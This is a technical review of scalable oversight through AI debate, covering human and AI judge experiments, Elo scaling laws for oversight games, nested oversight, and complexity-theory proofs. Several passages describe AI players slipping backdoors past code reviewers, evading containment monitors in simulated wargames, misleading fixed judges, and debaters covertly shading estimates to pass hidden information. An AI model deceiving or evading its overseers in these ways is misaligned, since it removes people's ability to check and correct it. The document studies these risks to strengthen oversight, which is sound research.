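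Carro and colleagues also had eight AI models judge the debates. The table shows each model's accuracy without any induced belief, next to the result for people.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, judging alone | 41.3% | 57.6% | yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | no |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | no |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | yes |
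| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | no |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | no |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | no |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | no |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | yes |

People gained more accuracy from the debate than the AI models did, but every model except Gemma still ended up at least slightly more accurate than people. The larger models had probably learned most of these facts in training, so they started with high accuracy and had little room to improve, as with the strongest judge in the experiments by Kenton and colleagues.

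Carro and colleagues instructed the models to hold the false belief so that they would start out wrong. With this instruction, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 3.5% to 20.2%, while GPT-5.2 fell from 16.7% to 5.6% and Claude Sonnet 4 from 13.1% to 8.1%. But a model told to hold a false belief is not in the same position as a person who actually holds one. The prompt told the model to answer from the assigned perspective and also to revise its view if the debate gave strong enough reasons. GPT-5.2 may have kept to the assigned perspective as instructed, rather than failed to understand the debate.

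The small models had a different problem, a bias toward whichever argument came first. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the correct side's argument came first and 42.4% when it came second. For Gemma the figures were 67.7% and 27.3%. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no such effect. A debater could exploit this bias without having a better argument.

The comparison between people and models does not isolate intelligence, because they also differed in prior knowledge, in whether their false beliefs were real, and in the tasks they were used to. Judging a debate may be unfamiliar to models that developers have trained to answer questions directly. Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate works best when the judge is somewhat less capable than the debaters, but not too far behind. They did not vary this gap directly, and human judges fit the suggestion awkwardly, since people gained the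 most from debate even though Carro and colleagues presume they had the largest gap.

### Judges who know the AI is usually right

In ordinary use, unlike in consultancy, people ask a model that they know is usually right. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested judges in this situation. Over several weeks, 106 paid freelancers in the United Kingdom each answered 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, a constructed language. For each question, they first stated a probability for each answer, then saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew to be "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also got six suggestions from GPT-4 for checking its answer.

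The suggestions did not improve accuracy, which was 73% with them and 74% without. GPT-4's own answers were right 75% of the time, so the participants would have done about as well by accepting every one of them without doing the 16 hours of research. The research increased their confidence in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though by less than when it was right. Many participants said they had found nothing to contradict the AI and took this as support for its answer. One wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

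Part of the problem was the quality of GPT-4's suggestions. Domain experts thought that only 39% of those it made on the twelve questions it got wrong would lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

An earlier experiment by Recchia and colleagues came closer to debate. In it, 192 people answered difficult questions with the help of GPT-3.5, and half of them also saw a short AI argument for each of the two answers. GPT-3.5 alone was right 75% of the time. People who could only chat with it did significantly worse, at 69%. Those who also saw the two arguments were right 73% of the time. Recchia and colleagues say they know of no public test in which a protocol with human judges beat asking a frontier model for its best answer. Neither Rahman and colleagues nor Carro and colleagues made that harder comparison.

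Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed transcripts from the sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people using a chatbot beat both people alone and the chatbot alone. On the exam questions, participants who answered correctly had exchanged fewer messages with the model (4.5 on average) than those who answered incorrectly (5.6), and those who exchanged none did best. This suggests that people mostly gave their own answer when they knew it and deferred to the model when they didn't. This pattern did not appear on the questions about long stories, where people could rarely know the answer without help.

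Under this strategy, a judge who knows more raises the team's accuracy, but only on questions the judge could have answered without the model. As models improve, those questions make up a smaller share of the ones the model gets wrong, so the advantage of knowing more shrinks. A judge who can find the flaw in an answer they couldn't have produced would keep an advantage for longer.

### Ability and expertise

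None of the studies reported here measured the human judges' general cognitive ability or compared domain experts with laypeople on the same debates. There is therefore almost no direct evidence on how ability or expertise affects judging, the question that matters most for stronger human judges.

The closest evidence comes from an analysis by Recchia and colleagues, who asked their participants whether they had medical, legal or constructed-language experience. None of the three had a significant effect on the probability that people gave to the right answer (p ≥ 0.26). I don't think we should read much into this, because a yes-or-no answer is a crude measure of expertise. The analysis also averaged each effect over all 48 questions, so the surgery and translation questions would have diluted any advantage that lawyers had on the law questions. After accounting for experience, the analysis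 estimated that, with this protocol and these lay judges, judges varied about a third as much as questions did (a standard deviation of 0.29 against 0.85 in log-odds).

Rahman and colleagues recorded their judges' education but did not report accuracy by education. Like Khan and colleagues, they also filtered their judges by quality but did not compare those they kept with those they excluded.

The missing experiment is simple. Researchers would give the same debates to people who had taken a standard reasoning test, and to experts in the debate's subject and to laypeople, and report accuracy with and without the debate. The questions would have to be ones the experts can't answer unaided, since otherwise the result would only show that experts know more. The experiment would also have to be larger than the studies so far. Reliably distinguishing judges who are right 60% of the time from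 judges who are right 70% of the time would take about 350 independent verdicts from each group, and the main debate result of Carro and colleagues rests on 92.

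## How does the chance of successful oversight change as the capability gap grows?

Experiments with human judges are small and need questions with known answers, so they can't show how well oversight works when the AI is far more capable than the judges. Another approach uses AI models of differing ability as both overseer and overseen, measures how often the overseer wins in each pairing, and extrapolates the trend. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* does this with four games.

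### Rating the players

In each game, an AI tries to get past an overseer, and one of them wins. Fourteen language models played both roles in nearly every pairing, from Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, to the GPT-4o version that ChatGPT used in early 2025. From the results, the researchers gave each model two Elo scores per game, one as overseer and one as opponent. If *d* is the AI's score minus the overseer's, the overseer's chance of winning is

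*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

An overseer with the same Elo rating as the AI wins half the time. One rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of the time, and one rated 800 points lower wins about 1%. Gaining 100 points multiplies the overseer's ratio of wins to losses by about 1.8, whatever their starting rating.

The researchers compare this with the US limit for nuclear reactors, which is less than one case of core damage in 10,000 years of operation. By the formula, an overseer would need to be 1,600 points ahead of the AI to lose only one game in 10,000.

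These scores measure skill at one game. For general ability, the researchers used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two chatbots and vote for the better one. They assumed that general ability affects game skill in three stages:

- Below a minimum general rating, a player can't play the game at all, and its game score stays on a lower plateau. A toddler loses every game of chess.
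- Above the minimum, each extra point of general rating adds a fixed number of points to the game score. This number is the slope.
- Above a second threshold, the player has nothing left to learn, and its game score stays on an upper plateau. Two perfect players always tie at tic-tac-toe.

The researchers first checked this on a counting game. Two players take turns adding between one and four to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by starting with 1 and then bringing the total to 6, 11 and 16. Each model wrote a program to play the game, and all three stages appeared. The strongest models had found the best strategy and could not improve further. Some weaker models fit the pattern poorly, possibly because Arena ratings partly reflect which answers people like as well as ability.

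### What the four games showed

In the debate game, the judge is the overseer and the debaters are the opponent. The researchers followed the setup of Kenton and colleagues, with 20 question-answer pairs from each of four question sets. On common misconceptions, long stories and logic puzzles, the judge's score rose with its general ability, while the debaters' score stayed flat. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, neither score changed much.

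The flat line for debaters makes sense if a stronger model argues better for both sides, so its improvements cancel out. The result is good for oversight and supports using stronger judges, because the accuracy of the verdicts then depends on the judge's ability.

In the party game Mafia, five villagers act as the overseers, trying to identify the secret Mafia member and vote that player out. Both sides played better as their general ability increased, but the villagers improved faster.

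The other two games are Backdoor Code, in which the overseer inspects a program for a hidden flaw, and Wargames, in which a monitor tries to contain an AI in a simulated scenario. In Backdoor Code, the AI gained more from general ability than the overseer did, although the overseer started with an advantage. In Wargames, the overseer improved with general ability while the AI stayed roughly level.

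The slopes for the AI don't always measure deceptiveness. Much of the slope in Backdoor Code reflects programming skill. Stronger models won more often because they more often produced a program that worked, but their working programs were no more likely to get past the overseer than those written by weaker models.

### How much 100 points are worth

If the overseer's slope is *s* and the AI's is *t*, a gain of 100 points in the overseer's general ability raises the overseer's game score by 100*s*. The AI needs to gain 100*s*/*t* points of general ability to cancel this, so the scheme's ceiling rises by *s*/*t* points for every point the overseer gains.

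The researchers plot their fitted slopes without giving the values, so I invented the slopes in this table to match the pattern in each game. I assume the players start evenly matched and the AI then gains 400 points of general ability.

| Pattern | Overseer's slope | AI's slope | Overseer wins | Overseer wins after gaining 100 points | AI gain that cancels this |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal slopes | 1 | 1 | 9% | 15% | 100 points |
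| Like Mafia | 1.5 | 1 | 9% | 19% | 150 points |
| Like Backdoor Code | 0.5 | 1 | 9% | 12% | 50 points |
| Like debate | 1 | 0 | 50% | 64% | none |

In the debate pattern, verdicts stay equally accurate however strong the debaters become, so there is no ceiling in the usual sense, but the verdicts can still be too inaccurate to rely on. A judge who is right 60% of the time would be right 73% of the time after gaining 100 Elo points with a slope of 1, or 67% with a slope of 0.5.

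I wouldn't rely on the debaters' line staying flat for much stronger models. The models' general ratings span only 274 points, from 1103 to 1377, so even a 400-point gap is larger than any the researchers tested. They also prompted the models to debate rather than training them to. A debater trained on a judge's verdicts could learn that judge's systematic errors, which may make stronger debaters harder to judge. The researchers left out debaters who cooperate to deceive the judge, and cases where one side is easier to argue whether or not it is true.

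The slope could also be negative, since Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate. The model cannot represent this because it assumes that a more capable opponent is never easier to oversee.

### When a player is on a plateau

The table assumes that neither player is on a plateau. An overseer below the minimum ability gets no benefit from extra ability until they reach that minimum. In the equal-slopes example, if the overseer is 60 points short of the minimum, only 40 of the 100 points count, and the chance of winning rises from 9% to 11%. If the overseer is on the upper plateau, the chance stays at 9%.

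The overseer is much better off if the AI is on the upper plateau. The overseer's chance of success still rises from 9% to 15%, and further AI progress can't reduce it. An AI on the lower plateau can gain general ability for some time without becoming harder to oversee, but once it reaches the minimum, further gains make it harder to oversee. Good results with today's models may therefore be weak evidence about the next ones.

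The plateau that matters for human judges depends on the task. The judges in the experiment by Khan and colleagues made few reasoning errors, so they may have been near an upper plateau for that kind of question. A judge who cannot follow a debate because it is too technical would be on the lower plateau. In a debate between two answers, that should mean 50% accuracy, since the judge can always guess. But a judge with a false belief can do worse than guessing, as many participants did in the study by Carro and colleagues, and this model has no separate term for such errors.

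### Dividing the gap into steps

Nested oversight divides a large capability gap into smaller ones. A trusted overseer supervises a slightly stronger AI, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger one, and so on up to the target. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Using more steps makes each step easier but adds more opportunities to fail.

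When both slopes are 1 and the steps are equal, the chance of success with *n* steps is

*p* = [1 / (1 + 10^((*D*/*n* − *k*)/400))]^*n*

Here *D* is the total gap in general ability, and *k* is the overseer's advantage in points when both players are equally able. If *k* is zero, extra steps only lower the chance of success. For example, with a gap of 400 points, one step succeeds 9% of the time, two steps 6% and four steps 2%. If the game strongly favours the overseer, the best number of steps is about *D*/174, which is eight or nine for a gap of 1,500 points.

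To see what a stronger human adds, suppose a person is at the bottom of the chain, the gap is 800 points and *k* is 400. The person would win 10 out of 11 games against an equally able AI. Overseeing the target directly would succeed 9% of the time, compared with 25% for two steps and 33% for four, the best number.

If the person gains 100 points, the best chance rises to 38%, which multiplies the odds by 1.2, whereas in a single game the same gain would raise the chance from 9% to 15% and multiply the odds by 1.8. The gain helps less with a chain because it only shortens the chain slightly and leaves the AI overseers higher up no better at judging an AI of a given strength. Making the game 100 points more favourable to the overseer helps at every step and raises the best chance to 52%.

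These figures depend on my choice of slopes and *k*. Nested oversight can't help if the AI's slope is zero, because the intermediate AIs are then no easier to oversee than the final one.

The researchers applied the same method to their own fitted lines. For a gap of 400 points in general ability, they estimate these chances of success:

| Game | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
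| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The chance of success falls further for stronger AIs. Debate had a much higher success rate than the other games, but a judge who flipped a coin would score 50%, so debate gave almost no useful oversight at that gap. Wargames had the lowest rate even though the AI's slope was roughly flat, as it was in debate. A flat slope doesn't help much if the overseer starts far behind. The researchers therefore recommend games that favour the overseer from the start and in which extra ability helps the overseer more than the AI.

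These estimates could be too pessimistic, since the researchers considered only equal steps and unequal ones might work better. They could also be too optimistic, because the method assumes that an AI that has been successfully overseen can be trusted to oversee the next one, and winning one debate or one game of Mafia would not establish that.

### Putting people on the same scale

All the players in these games were AI models, and there is no accepted way to convert IQ points into Elo points. An IQ score compares a person with other people, on a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. An Arena rating comes from votes on chatbots' answers. So the 100-point Elo gain in these examples does not correspond to any known difference between people.

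However, we can compare people's skill at a particular game by converting their accuracy into Elo points. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, human judges were 88% accurate and GPT-4-Turbo was 76% accurate, which puts the humans about 146 points ahead. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, the better half of the human judges were probably at least 160 points ahead of the other half, though part of that gap must be luck.

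Differences of about 100 points in judging skill therefore seem plausible among ordinary people. But these are differences in game scores, and they don't show how much general ability produced them.

Even if we knew the conversion, a single gain in human ability would help for only a limited time in most of these games. Suppose, for illustration, that AI gains 100 points of general ability per year. A person who gained 100 points once, through training or future cognitive enhancement, would return to their original odds of success after a year if the human and AI slopes were equal. This would take 18 months with the Mafia pattern and six months with the Backdoor Code pattern. The gain would last indefinitely only if the AI's slope was zero or the AI had reached its upper plateau. Otherwise, human ability would have to keep rising or the protocol would have to improve to maintain those odds.

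### A fixed judge against a stronger optimiser

An Elo score summarises how a model usually performs. It doesn't capture what happens when an AI searches for evidence that will fool a particular judge. An experiment posted on a forum in 2026 tested this with images, adapting one from the original debate paper by Irving and colleagues.

The judge was a small neural network that had to identify a picture from four of its 36 squares. The experimenters trained it on randomly chosen squares and then kept it fixed. In consultancy, a single AI that could see the whole picture named its contents and chose the four squares to reveal. In debate, an opponent chose two of the four squares to make the judge doubt the first AI's answer.

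The experimenters calculated the best possible move against the judge instead of training these AIs. They made an AI weaker by having it choose at random from a larger set of its best moves. The weakest AI revealed random squares and named whatever the judge would favour on average across all 58,905 possible selections.

The table shows how often the AI named the right answer. The pictures were images of handwritten digits, images of clothing, and photographs of animals and vehicles. In the altered versions, the experimenters removed simple statistical differences between the categories.

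| Pictures | Weakest AI | Strongest AI, consultancy | Strongest AI, debate | Similar network that sees the whole picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% | 99.2% |
| Digits, altered | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.3% | 99.7% |
| Clothing | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.6% | 90.5% |
| Clothing, altered | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.6% | 97.0% |
| Photographs | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% | 70.9% |
| Photographs, altered | 44.4% | 31.5% | 40.3% | 69.6% |

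As the consultant became stronger, its answers became less accurate on all six sets, by between 3.1 and 22.8 percentage points. A strong consultant could find unusual combinations of squares that made the judge confident in a wrong answer, and then give that answer. The opponent in debate prevented most of this. Accuracy in debate with the strongest AIs was between 4.0 points lower and 1.8 points higher than with the weakest.

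This fits the flat line for debaters in the Elo study, and here the debaters played as well as possible against the judge. Debate protected the weak judge here, but it did little to turn the AI's extra ability into better answers. Even at its best setting, debate beat the weakest AI by at most 2.9 points, and it remained far behind the network that could see everything.

The weakest AI may also have done unusually well because random squares from a picture are often informative. Random lines from a book would rarely answer a question about it, so debate might add more in other settings.

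When the experimenters kept training the judge on the squares that the AIs chose, using the correct answers, debate lost its advantage over consultancy. When the judge could also see the AI's answer, consultancy produced the right answer for 94.4% of the digits, and the best version of debate for 94.1%. On the altered clothing pictures, consultancy reached 75.5%, up from 50.6% with the fixed judge.

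Some of that improvement may have come from a weaker consultant, which searched only 1,296 selections in these runs, and from a slightly different judge network. Even so, the improvement suggests that practice against misleading evidence can partly replace an opponent. The judge did not need greater general ability, but it had to be told the right answers during training. Human judges can get such feedback only on questions that someone can already answer.

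## What is a stronger judge worth in complexity theory?

Complexity theorists treat the judge as an algorithm with limited time or memory and ask which questions a debate in front of it can settle. They prove their answers, so the results hold for debaters far more capable than any that exist, but only under each proof's assumptions.

### Three classes of question

Complexity theorists sort yes-or-no questions by how fast the work of answering them grows with the length of the question, *n*.

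P contains the questions that an algorithm can answer in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial, such as *n*² or *n*³. Whether a number is prime is one of them. NP contains the questions where a "yes" has a proof, or witness, that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Finding a seating plan that keeps every pair of enemies at different tables may take a very long search, but anyone can check a finished plan quickly. PSPACE contains the questions that an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limit on turns. The number of lines of play is astronomical, but an algorithm can explore them one at a time and reuse its memory.

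Every question in P is also in NP, and every question in NP is also in PSPACE. Most researchers believe that PSPACE is much larger than P, though nobody has proved it.

Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an arbitrary polynomial-time algorithm, put no limit on the AIs' computing power, and worked out which problems the judge could decide with different kinds of help.

| Help for the judge | What settles the question | Class |
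|---|---|---|
| None | The judge's own computation | P |
| One adviser, who offers a proof | Whether any proof passes the judge's check | NP |
| Two debaters with one move each | Whether Alice has a move that beats every reply by Bob | Σ₂P, two levels above P |
| Two debaters with polynomially many moves | Whether Alice can win whatever Bob does | PSPACE |

The single adviser may be dishonest. A false proof fails the check, so the adviser can't convince the judge of a wrong "yes". But if the adviser gives no proof, the judge can't tell whether the answer is "no" or the adviser is withholding the proof.

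A second debater solves this problem. By a standard result, every PSPACE question can be converted into a game in which Alice and Bob take turns, with Alice moving first, and a polynomial-time check decides the winner. Alice has a winning strategy if the answer to the question is "yes", and Bob has one if it is "no", so the winner under perfect play reveals the answer.

If each of 100 moves offers two options, there are about 10^30 possible debates. The answer depends on the whole tree of them, but the judge needs to read only one path through it, because the debaters have already searched the tree and each picks the move that leaves the opponent worst off. Irving and colleagues compare this to an amateur watching two Go professionals. The amateur can't evaluate the moves but can count the final score, and the winner of even one game is probably the better player.

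The theorem already allows the judge any polynomial amount of time, so a judge who works a thousand times faster adds no new questions to the class. But the theorem also allows a different judge for every problem, while a person is one particular judge, who may be unable to carry out the check a given problem needs.

### Halving a computation of a million steps

Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about the result of a computation with 2^20 (1,048,576) steps. Both accept the starting state and the rules for each step. Alice claims a final state and a state for the halfway point. If her final state is wrong, at least one of the halves contains an error. Bob picks the half he thinks is wrong, and Alice gives the state at its midpoint. They repeat this until one step is left. After one round 524,288 steps remain in dispute, after 10 rounds 1,024 remain, and after 20 rounds one remains. The judge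 checks whether that step follows the rules.

A judge who can check more than one step can stop the debate sooner. The number of rounds is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the computation's length to the number of steps the judge can check.

| Steps the judge can check | Rounds for 2^20 steps | Rounds for 2^40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 40 |
| 32 | 15 | 35 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 30 |
| 32,768 | 5 | 25 |

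A judge who is a thousand times stronger needs ten fewer rounds, while an AI computation that is a million times longer requires twenty more. This is much more favourable to the overseer than the Elo model with equal slopes, where the overseer has to match every gain the AI makes.

Irving and colleagues apply the same method to counting the primes below 2^*n*. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, and Bob says which half she has miscounted. They repeat this on the half Bob picks until one number is left. The judge only has to add and subtract along the way and test whether the last number is prime. For *n* = 200, the range contains about 10^60 numbers and the fastest known method would take about 10^30 steps, but the debate takes 200 rounds.

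However, the verdict depends entirely on the final check, so the liar wins if the judge gets it wrong. Using a judge's extra speed to shorten the debate can make errors more likely. If a judge randomly slips on one step in 1,000, checking 1,024 steps instead of one raises the chance of at least one slip from 0.1% to 64%, although some slips would not change the verdict. It would be safer to keep all 20 rounds and have the judge check the last step five times, going with the majority. If the slips are independent, the majority would be wrong about once in 100 million debates. Repetition doesn't help with a systematic error, since the judge would make the same mistake all five times, and a dishonest Alice could put her false step where the judge makes that mistake.

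The halving game also requires Bob to know which half is wrong in every round. If he guessed, he might reach the false step only once in about a million debates, so catching it would take the judge as much work as checking the whole computation. The game works only for deterministic computations, in which each state determines the next one.

### Limiting the debaters' work

In the 2018 theorem, an honest debater may need to take exponentially many steps, which no real AI can do. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) requires that the honest debater win with only polynomial work, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge must do far less work than either debater.

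They treat human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers one short question at a time, such as whether a clause in a contract is acceptable. The debaters can also consult it, which represents a trained model's ability to predict people's answers. When the judge consults it, a real person has to answer, so the number of the judge's consultations measures how much human work the protocol needs.

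The table gives their three main results, without constant factors. The computation takes *T* steps and needs *S* bits of memory, and a question to the human is *l* bits long. *K* measures how strongly the final answer depends on the human answers.

| Setting | Honest debater's work | Judge's work | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human answers never vary | *T* log *T* | *S* log *T* | a fixed number |
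| Human answers never vary, with cross-examination | *T* log *T* | *l* log *T* | a fixed number |
| Human answers vary at random, with cross-examination | *K*²*T* log *T* | *K*² + *l* log *T* | about *K*² |

The protocol in the first row is the halving game. *S* appears because the judge has to read the whole state of the computation at every midpoint.

Cross-examination removes that burden. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues described it in *Writeup*, an account of OpenAI research from late 2019. Alice writes out the entire computation, Bob names the line he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that line and the few entries it depends on. The debaters and the judge can also question separate copies of a debater that have not seen the rest of the exchange. This makes it harder for a liar to adapt her story to each new question, because the copies must give consistent answers without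 communicating.

Suppose the state is a million bits long and a question to the human is 1,000 bits long. Ignoring constants, the judge reads about 20 million bits in the halving game and about 20,000 with cross-examination. Without cross-examination, a judge would have to read a thousand times faster to save as much time.

The third row covers people who disagree or change their minds. If the probability of a "yes" shifts by at most one percentage point on every question to the human, the probability of the final answer shifts by less than *K* points. A small *K* means slight differences in human opinion do not add up to a different result. The protocol saves work only if *K* grows more slowly than the square root of *T*. The judge then accepts a true claim at least 60% of the time and a false one at most 40%, and repeating the debate widens the gap.

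For example, a researcher asks an AI to review studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, leaving out any study with a clear methodological flaw. Alice estimates that three quarters of people would find such a flaw in a particular study. If Bob disputes this, human raters consider the study, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to her estimate. By definition the right answer is whatever the raters would say, so they cannot be wrong. Replacing them with more expert raters changes what counts as right but doesn't make the protocol better at finding the right answer.

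The number of human judgements can also be very large. For *K* = 1, the published protocol uses 192 × 150² × log 100, or about 20 million, answers to settle one dispute. A tighter analysis could probably reduce this, but the judge must detect an error of 1/600 in Alice's estimate, and an ordinary poll needs roughly 360,000 answers for a margin of error that small.

A further theorem covers problems where the AI proposes its own solution and argues for it. If a person could verify the argument by reading all of it, however long that took, then a debate can verify it with the same small number of human judgements. A more able person could follow more arguments, so the theorem would cover more problems, but it doesn't show how many more. The theorem also assumes that the debaters can predict human judgement very accurately on any question.

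### How little the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines the debate query complexity of a question as the fewest bits a judge must read, from the input and transcript together, to always reach the right verdict when the honest debater plays well. The definition puts no limit on the length of the transcript or the debaters' computing power.

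If a circuit of *m* logic gates can answer the question, the judge needs to read at most log₂(*m*) + 3 bits. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one that he says is wrong. The judge reads the address of that gate, which takes log₂(*m*) bits, and then three more bits for its output and two inputs. The total is 23 bits for a circuit with 2^20 gates and 33 for one a thousand times larger. If the answer can depend on every bit of an *n*-bit input, the judge must read at least log₂(*n*) bits, because a judge who reads fewer has too few possible places to look.

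Their main theorem is that the questions a judge can settle by reading a number of bits proportional to log *n* are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE plus a short hint that can depend only on the question's length. The proof applies cross-examination to the judge's own reasoning. Alice writes out every step the original judge would take to reach a verdict, Bob points to one step, and the new judge checks only that one. A judge who can check a single logic gate can therefore replace one who would have needed a million steps.

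Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that for an input of a million bits, the judge needs to read only around 20 bits, however complex the problem. That is close to the theoretical minimum. Their upper bound depends on the size of the judge's circuit, and would be 43 bits for a circuit with *n*² gates, where *n* is the input length. A human could easily read either amount. If the judge can choose at random what to read and be wrong up to a third of the time, the minimum falls only from about 20 bits to 17.

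The theorem requires debaters who know every detail of the judge's procedure, and nobody can write out a human judge's reasoning as a circuit. The open problems listed by Brown-Cohen and colleagues include judges whose workings are hidden and debaters with limited computing power.

A judge who reads so little also needs little memory. *Checking generalized debates with small space and randomness* (2012) considers judges whose memory grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. It proves that if some messages are private, such a judge can't settle any problem outside PSPACE in polynomial time, even with unlimited random choices.

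### When the honest debater can't find the error

The protocols so far assume that the honest debater can find the false step. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that finding it may be much harder than making the false argument. This is the difficulty behind obfuscated arguments. In the paper's protocol, Bob doesn't have to know which part of the argument is wrong.

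Suppose Alice claims that most published papers on a topic support a conclusion, and says that two thirds of them do. If most of them don't, at least a quarter of the papers she counted must be false examples, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of catching her by picking one of those papers at random. If Alice instead says that 50 of 99 papers support the conclusion, a single false example could overturn her majority, and Bob's chance could be only one in 50. The rules therefore let Bob win by showing that her argument is too sensitive to small errors.

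Li and colleagues measure this sensitivity with *ρ*, which is 4 in the two-thirds case and 50 in the 50-of-99 case. Bob's chance of picking a false subclaim is at least 1/*ρ*. Alice then has to defend that subclaim by splitting it in turn, and after *d* levels the debate reaches a question that a human can answer directly. Bob therefore catches a false claim with probability at least 1/*ρ*^*d*, and repeating the debate raises this as high as necessary. Each repetition needs one human judgement.

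A stronger judge helps much more here than in the halving game. A judge who can reliably decide larger subclaims ends the debate at a higher level, and each level saved divides the number of human judgements by *ρ*. The table assumes 99 subclaims per level and *ρ* = 4.

| Levels before the judge can decide | Questions at the bottom of the full tree | Human judgements to catch a false claim 95% of the time |
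|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 9.5 billion | about 3,070 |
| 4 | about 96 million | about 770 |
| 3 | about 970,000 | about 190 |

Most of the saving comes from the protocol itself, but a judge who can decide questions two levels higher needs to make only a sixteenth as many judgements. This assumes the judge is as accurate on the larger questions as on the smaller ones.

Li and colleagues prove that if human judgement is a black box, any protocol for such an argument needs a number of judgements proportional to *ρ*^*d*. In the five-level case, a protocol needs at least 819 judgements to be right 90% of the time. They therefore suggest two possible ways forward, using more information about how the judge works or exploiting the limits on Alice's computing power. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) had already dealt with arguments of the same kind, but with weaker guarantees.

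For some arguments that tolerate errors, the judge doesn't need a second AI either. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate requires two AIs of equal ability, one of them truthful. A classic theorem from 1992 shows that a judge who questions one untrusted adviser can settle any question in PSPACE, far more than the judge can settle with a single written proof. But the theorem's proof breaks down when the computation includes a black box such as human judgement. Chen and colleagues show that questioning one adviser still works if the final answer stays the same when a small share of the human judgements are wrong. If the answer can tolerate 1% of errors, the judge needs on the order of 100 human judgements, provided that the adviser's computing power is limited. No such method can work for every computation, because if an answer depends on every judgement being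 right, the judge has to check them all.

### What the proofs assume

In these proofs, once a judge can correctly answer the smallest questions into which the debaters can split the dispute, more speed or memory adds little, except where the honest debater can't find the error. In a formal computation, the smallest question concerns one logic gate, and almost anyone could learn to check it. In the caffeine review, it is whether a study has a clear flaw, which may take years of training to see. A judge who gets the smallest question wrong gains nothing from more rounds. Judges can get it wrong even in an easily formalised subject, as the best judge did in the logic debates of Kenton and colleagues.

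The 2018 theorem also depends on optimal play. If Bob misses Alice's false step, the judge learns nothing about the rest of the tree from the path it reads. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, a forum post, notes that without optimal play, debate reaches a smaller class of questions. Irving and colleagues present their complexity results as analogies only and don't expect practical machine learning to solve all of PSPACE. Training may produce two debaters who are good at persuasion but poor at finding errors, and theorems that assume optimal play don't apply to them.

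To apply any of the theorems, someone has to state what a valid step is and how the answers to the parts determine the answer to the whole. This is straightforward for a circuit and possible for a literature review with written criteria, but nobody can do it for some questions. When the question is whether a government should adopt a policy, for example, people may disagree about which considerations belong in the argument and how much weight each deserves. A wiser judge might help a great deal in making those choices, but the proofs assume they have already been made.

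*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that even when the verdict is correct, a debater who wins honestly can use the transcript to influence the judge on another matter. In the protocol for varying human answers, Alice's probability estimates only have to be approximately right. She could shade each one slightly upwards if some unrelated claim is true and downwards if it is false. Each shift is too small to lose her the debate, but the total information passed to the judge can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues propose having the cross-examiner look for consistent deviations across several rounds. This would limit the shading but not rule it out, and it would require more work from the judge.

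## Which judge errors can a protocol correct, and which can it not?

The complexity proofs assume that the judge answers the last small question correctly and that the honest debater can find the flaw in the opponent's argument. Real judges and debaters will sometimes fail. Taking a majority vote of several judges corrects some mistakes, but not those that most judges make, and a debater can learn to exploit these. The honest debater can also lose without any judge error if the flaw is too hard to find.

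### Three judges with the same blind spot

Suppose a judge is right about 80% of debates. If three such judges vote separately and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is wrong only when at least two err on the same debate, which happens in 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4% of debates. A single judge would have to be right about 90% of the time to do as well.

The gain disappears if the judges make the same mistakes. In each row of this table, every judge is right 80% of the time.

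| Judges' mistakes | One judge | Three judges | Eleven judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 80% | 89.6% | 98.8% |
| Half of them shared | 80% | 86.9% | 90.0% |
| All shared | 80% | 80% | 80% |

In the middle row, all the judges are wrong on the same 10% of questions and make random errors on about 11% of the rest. Using eleven judges removes nearly all the random errors but none of the shared ones.

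The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 that when judges make mistakes independently, a majority vote is more accurate than a single judge if each judge is right more than half the time, and less accurate if each is right less than half the time. If each judge is right 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35% of the time and a majority of eleven 25%. In the study by Carro and colleagues, people who began with a false belief were right 44.4% of the time. A majority of three such people voting independently would be right about 42% of the time, slightly less often than one of them alone.

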